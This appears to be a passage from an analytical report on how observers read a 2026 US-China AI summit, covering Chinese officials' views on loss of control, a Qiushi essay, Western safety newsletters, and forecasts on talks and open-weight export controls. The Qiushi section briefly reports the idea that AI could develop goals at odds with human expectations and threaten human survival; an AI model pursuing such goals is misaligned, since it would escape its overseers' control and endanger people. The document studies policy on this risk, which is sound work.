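| Sheehan, in Thompson | The AI Plus plan | The September documents, absent from his opening answer |

Concordia and Lee differ mostly in emphasis. Lee mentions the loss-of-control passages that Concordia headlined, and Concordia's headlines are compatible with the party putting political security first. They would probably agree on the month's facts but still leave readers with opposite impressions.

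Specialists disagree about the facts of what the companies are doing. Chorzempa believes Chinese labs are seriously pursuing AGI, while others have long insisted that neither the labs nor the government were devoting much money and computing power to it. More evidence for Chorzempa's view has emerged, including a leaked transcript from May in which DeepSeek's founder told investors he was committed to AGI. This doesn't contradict Sheehan's remark about undecided leaders, since a company can have an ambition that the Politburo doesn't share.

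Interpreters also disagree about what Beijing rejected. Trump claimed that China, like him, wanted to leave AI where it was. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, made the narrower claim in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Lim's reading is close to Su's. The September statements don't show whether Beijing would also reject a slowdown on equal terms, because nobody had offered it one.

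The last factual question is whether Chinese officials fear losing control of AI at all. The CAC has written about the possibility since 2024, so the AI-generated summary of Kuo's article is wrong if it means that officials ignore it. How much it worries them is still unknown. Budgets or binding tests for dangerous capabilities would be better evidence of their concern than another warning.

### The readings reach Western safety circles

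The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, covered the summit in its September 29 newsletter, *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), under the headline "The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI." The newsletter discussed the summit alongside the UN General Assembly and led with diplomacy, as Concordia's brief #30 did two weeks later. The headline puts the start of the dialogue a little late, because the two governments had agreed in May to set one up and had held talks in Geneva in 2024.

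Concordia staff presented their own account directly to OpenAI employees in October. Carnegie's reading had reached LessWrong by November in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post quoted Sheehan on a new party text, gave an alternative translation of the text's key phrase, linked to China's official record of a later summit, and covered both Chinese and Western reactions. LessWrong's 2023 post on China's safety community cited no sources, so its readers had much less to check.

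The post's author thought that Chinese AI companies were beginning to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, and suspected that this shapes how they think about risk. This usefully refines Chorzempa's view, because a company may expect machines as capable as people without expecting ones that people can't control.

### Forecasts and what happened by early December

The new party text was an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published in mid-November. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The essay doesn't call for a slowdown, and it may express the journal's own view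 rather than a change of policy.

The essay counts against the idea that the Chinese leadership's circle simply trusts the state to shut down AI systems. It also weakens Lee's view that concern about frontier risk had little institutional weight, though one essay doesn't give people with that concern any power over companies.

Several forecasts about the official talks were still open at the start of December:

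- **The next meeting.** The White House said in September that the new dialogue would meet by November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". A meeting of presidents is not the same as a working session of the dialogue, and China's short record of the meeting added little detail.
- **Who speaks for China.** Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, considered the NDRC a likely leader of the Chinese delegation, with the foreign ministry's arms control department as the alternative and the finance ministry as a possible co-lead. The September talks ran through He Lifeng and the trade negotiators, which slightly favors the economic agencies.
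- **Bureaucratic obstacles.** Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicted in June that the dialogue would struggle because neither government has a body that combines technical testing with authority over national security and diplomacy. The lack of detail from Shenzhen fits this forecast, but plain mistrust would have produced the same result.

The German Marshall Fund had expected little from the September summit beyond a foundation for later coordination, and so far that looks about right. Thorbecke (2026) was somewhat more hopeful on December 1, arguing in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

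Concordia made the forecast that matters most to developers abroad. On October 29, its brief #31 explained what China's new AI export controls "really mean" and said they were "not the end of open weight", meaning models that anyone can download. It had been reasonable to worry about access to these models. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) relayed a July Reuters report that officials were discussing export limits or licenses for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. A few weeks before that report, the United States had blocked foreigners from using some of Anthropic's best models.

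Beijing has good reasons to keep allowing the release of open models. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, these models broaden the market for Chinese chips and spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries. Jamestown expected that officials might introduce "tiered governance" to deal with the risks. This could let most releases continue while holding back the most dangerous models. Concordia would then be right about open weights in general, but developers abroad might still lose access to the models they want most.

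The evidence by early December was indirect. In November, staff from Concordia and Zhipu published a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models, which suggests they did not expect such releases to stop. That month Maxwell reported that the Trump administration was considering disclosure rules for American companies that use Chinese models. But companies can keep running weights they downloaded before the controls, so continued use proves little. The better test is whether DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba release their next flagship models in full for download, or release only smaller versions and keep the strongest models on their own servers.
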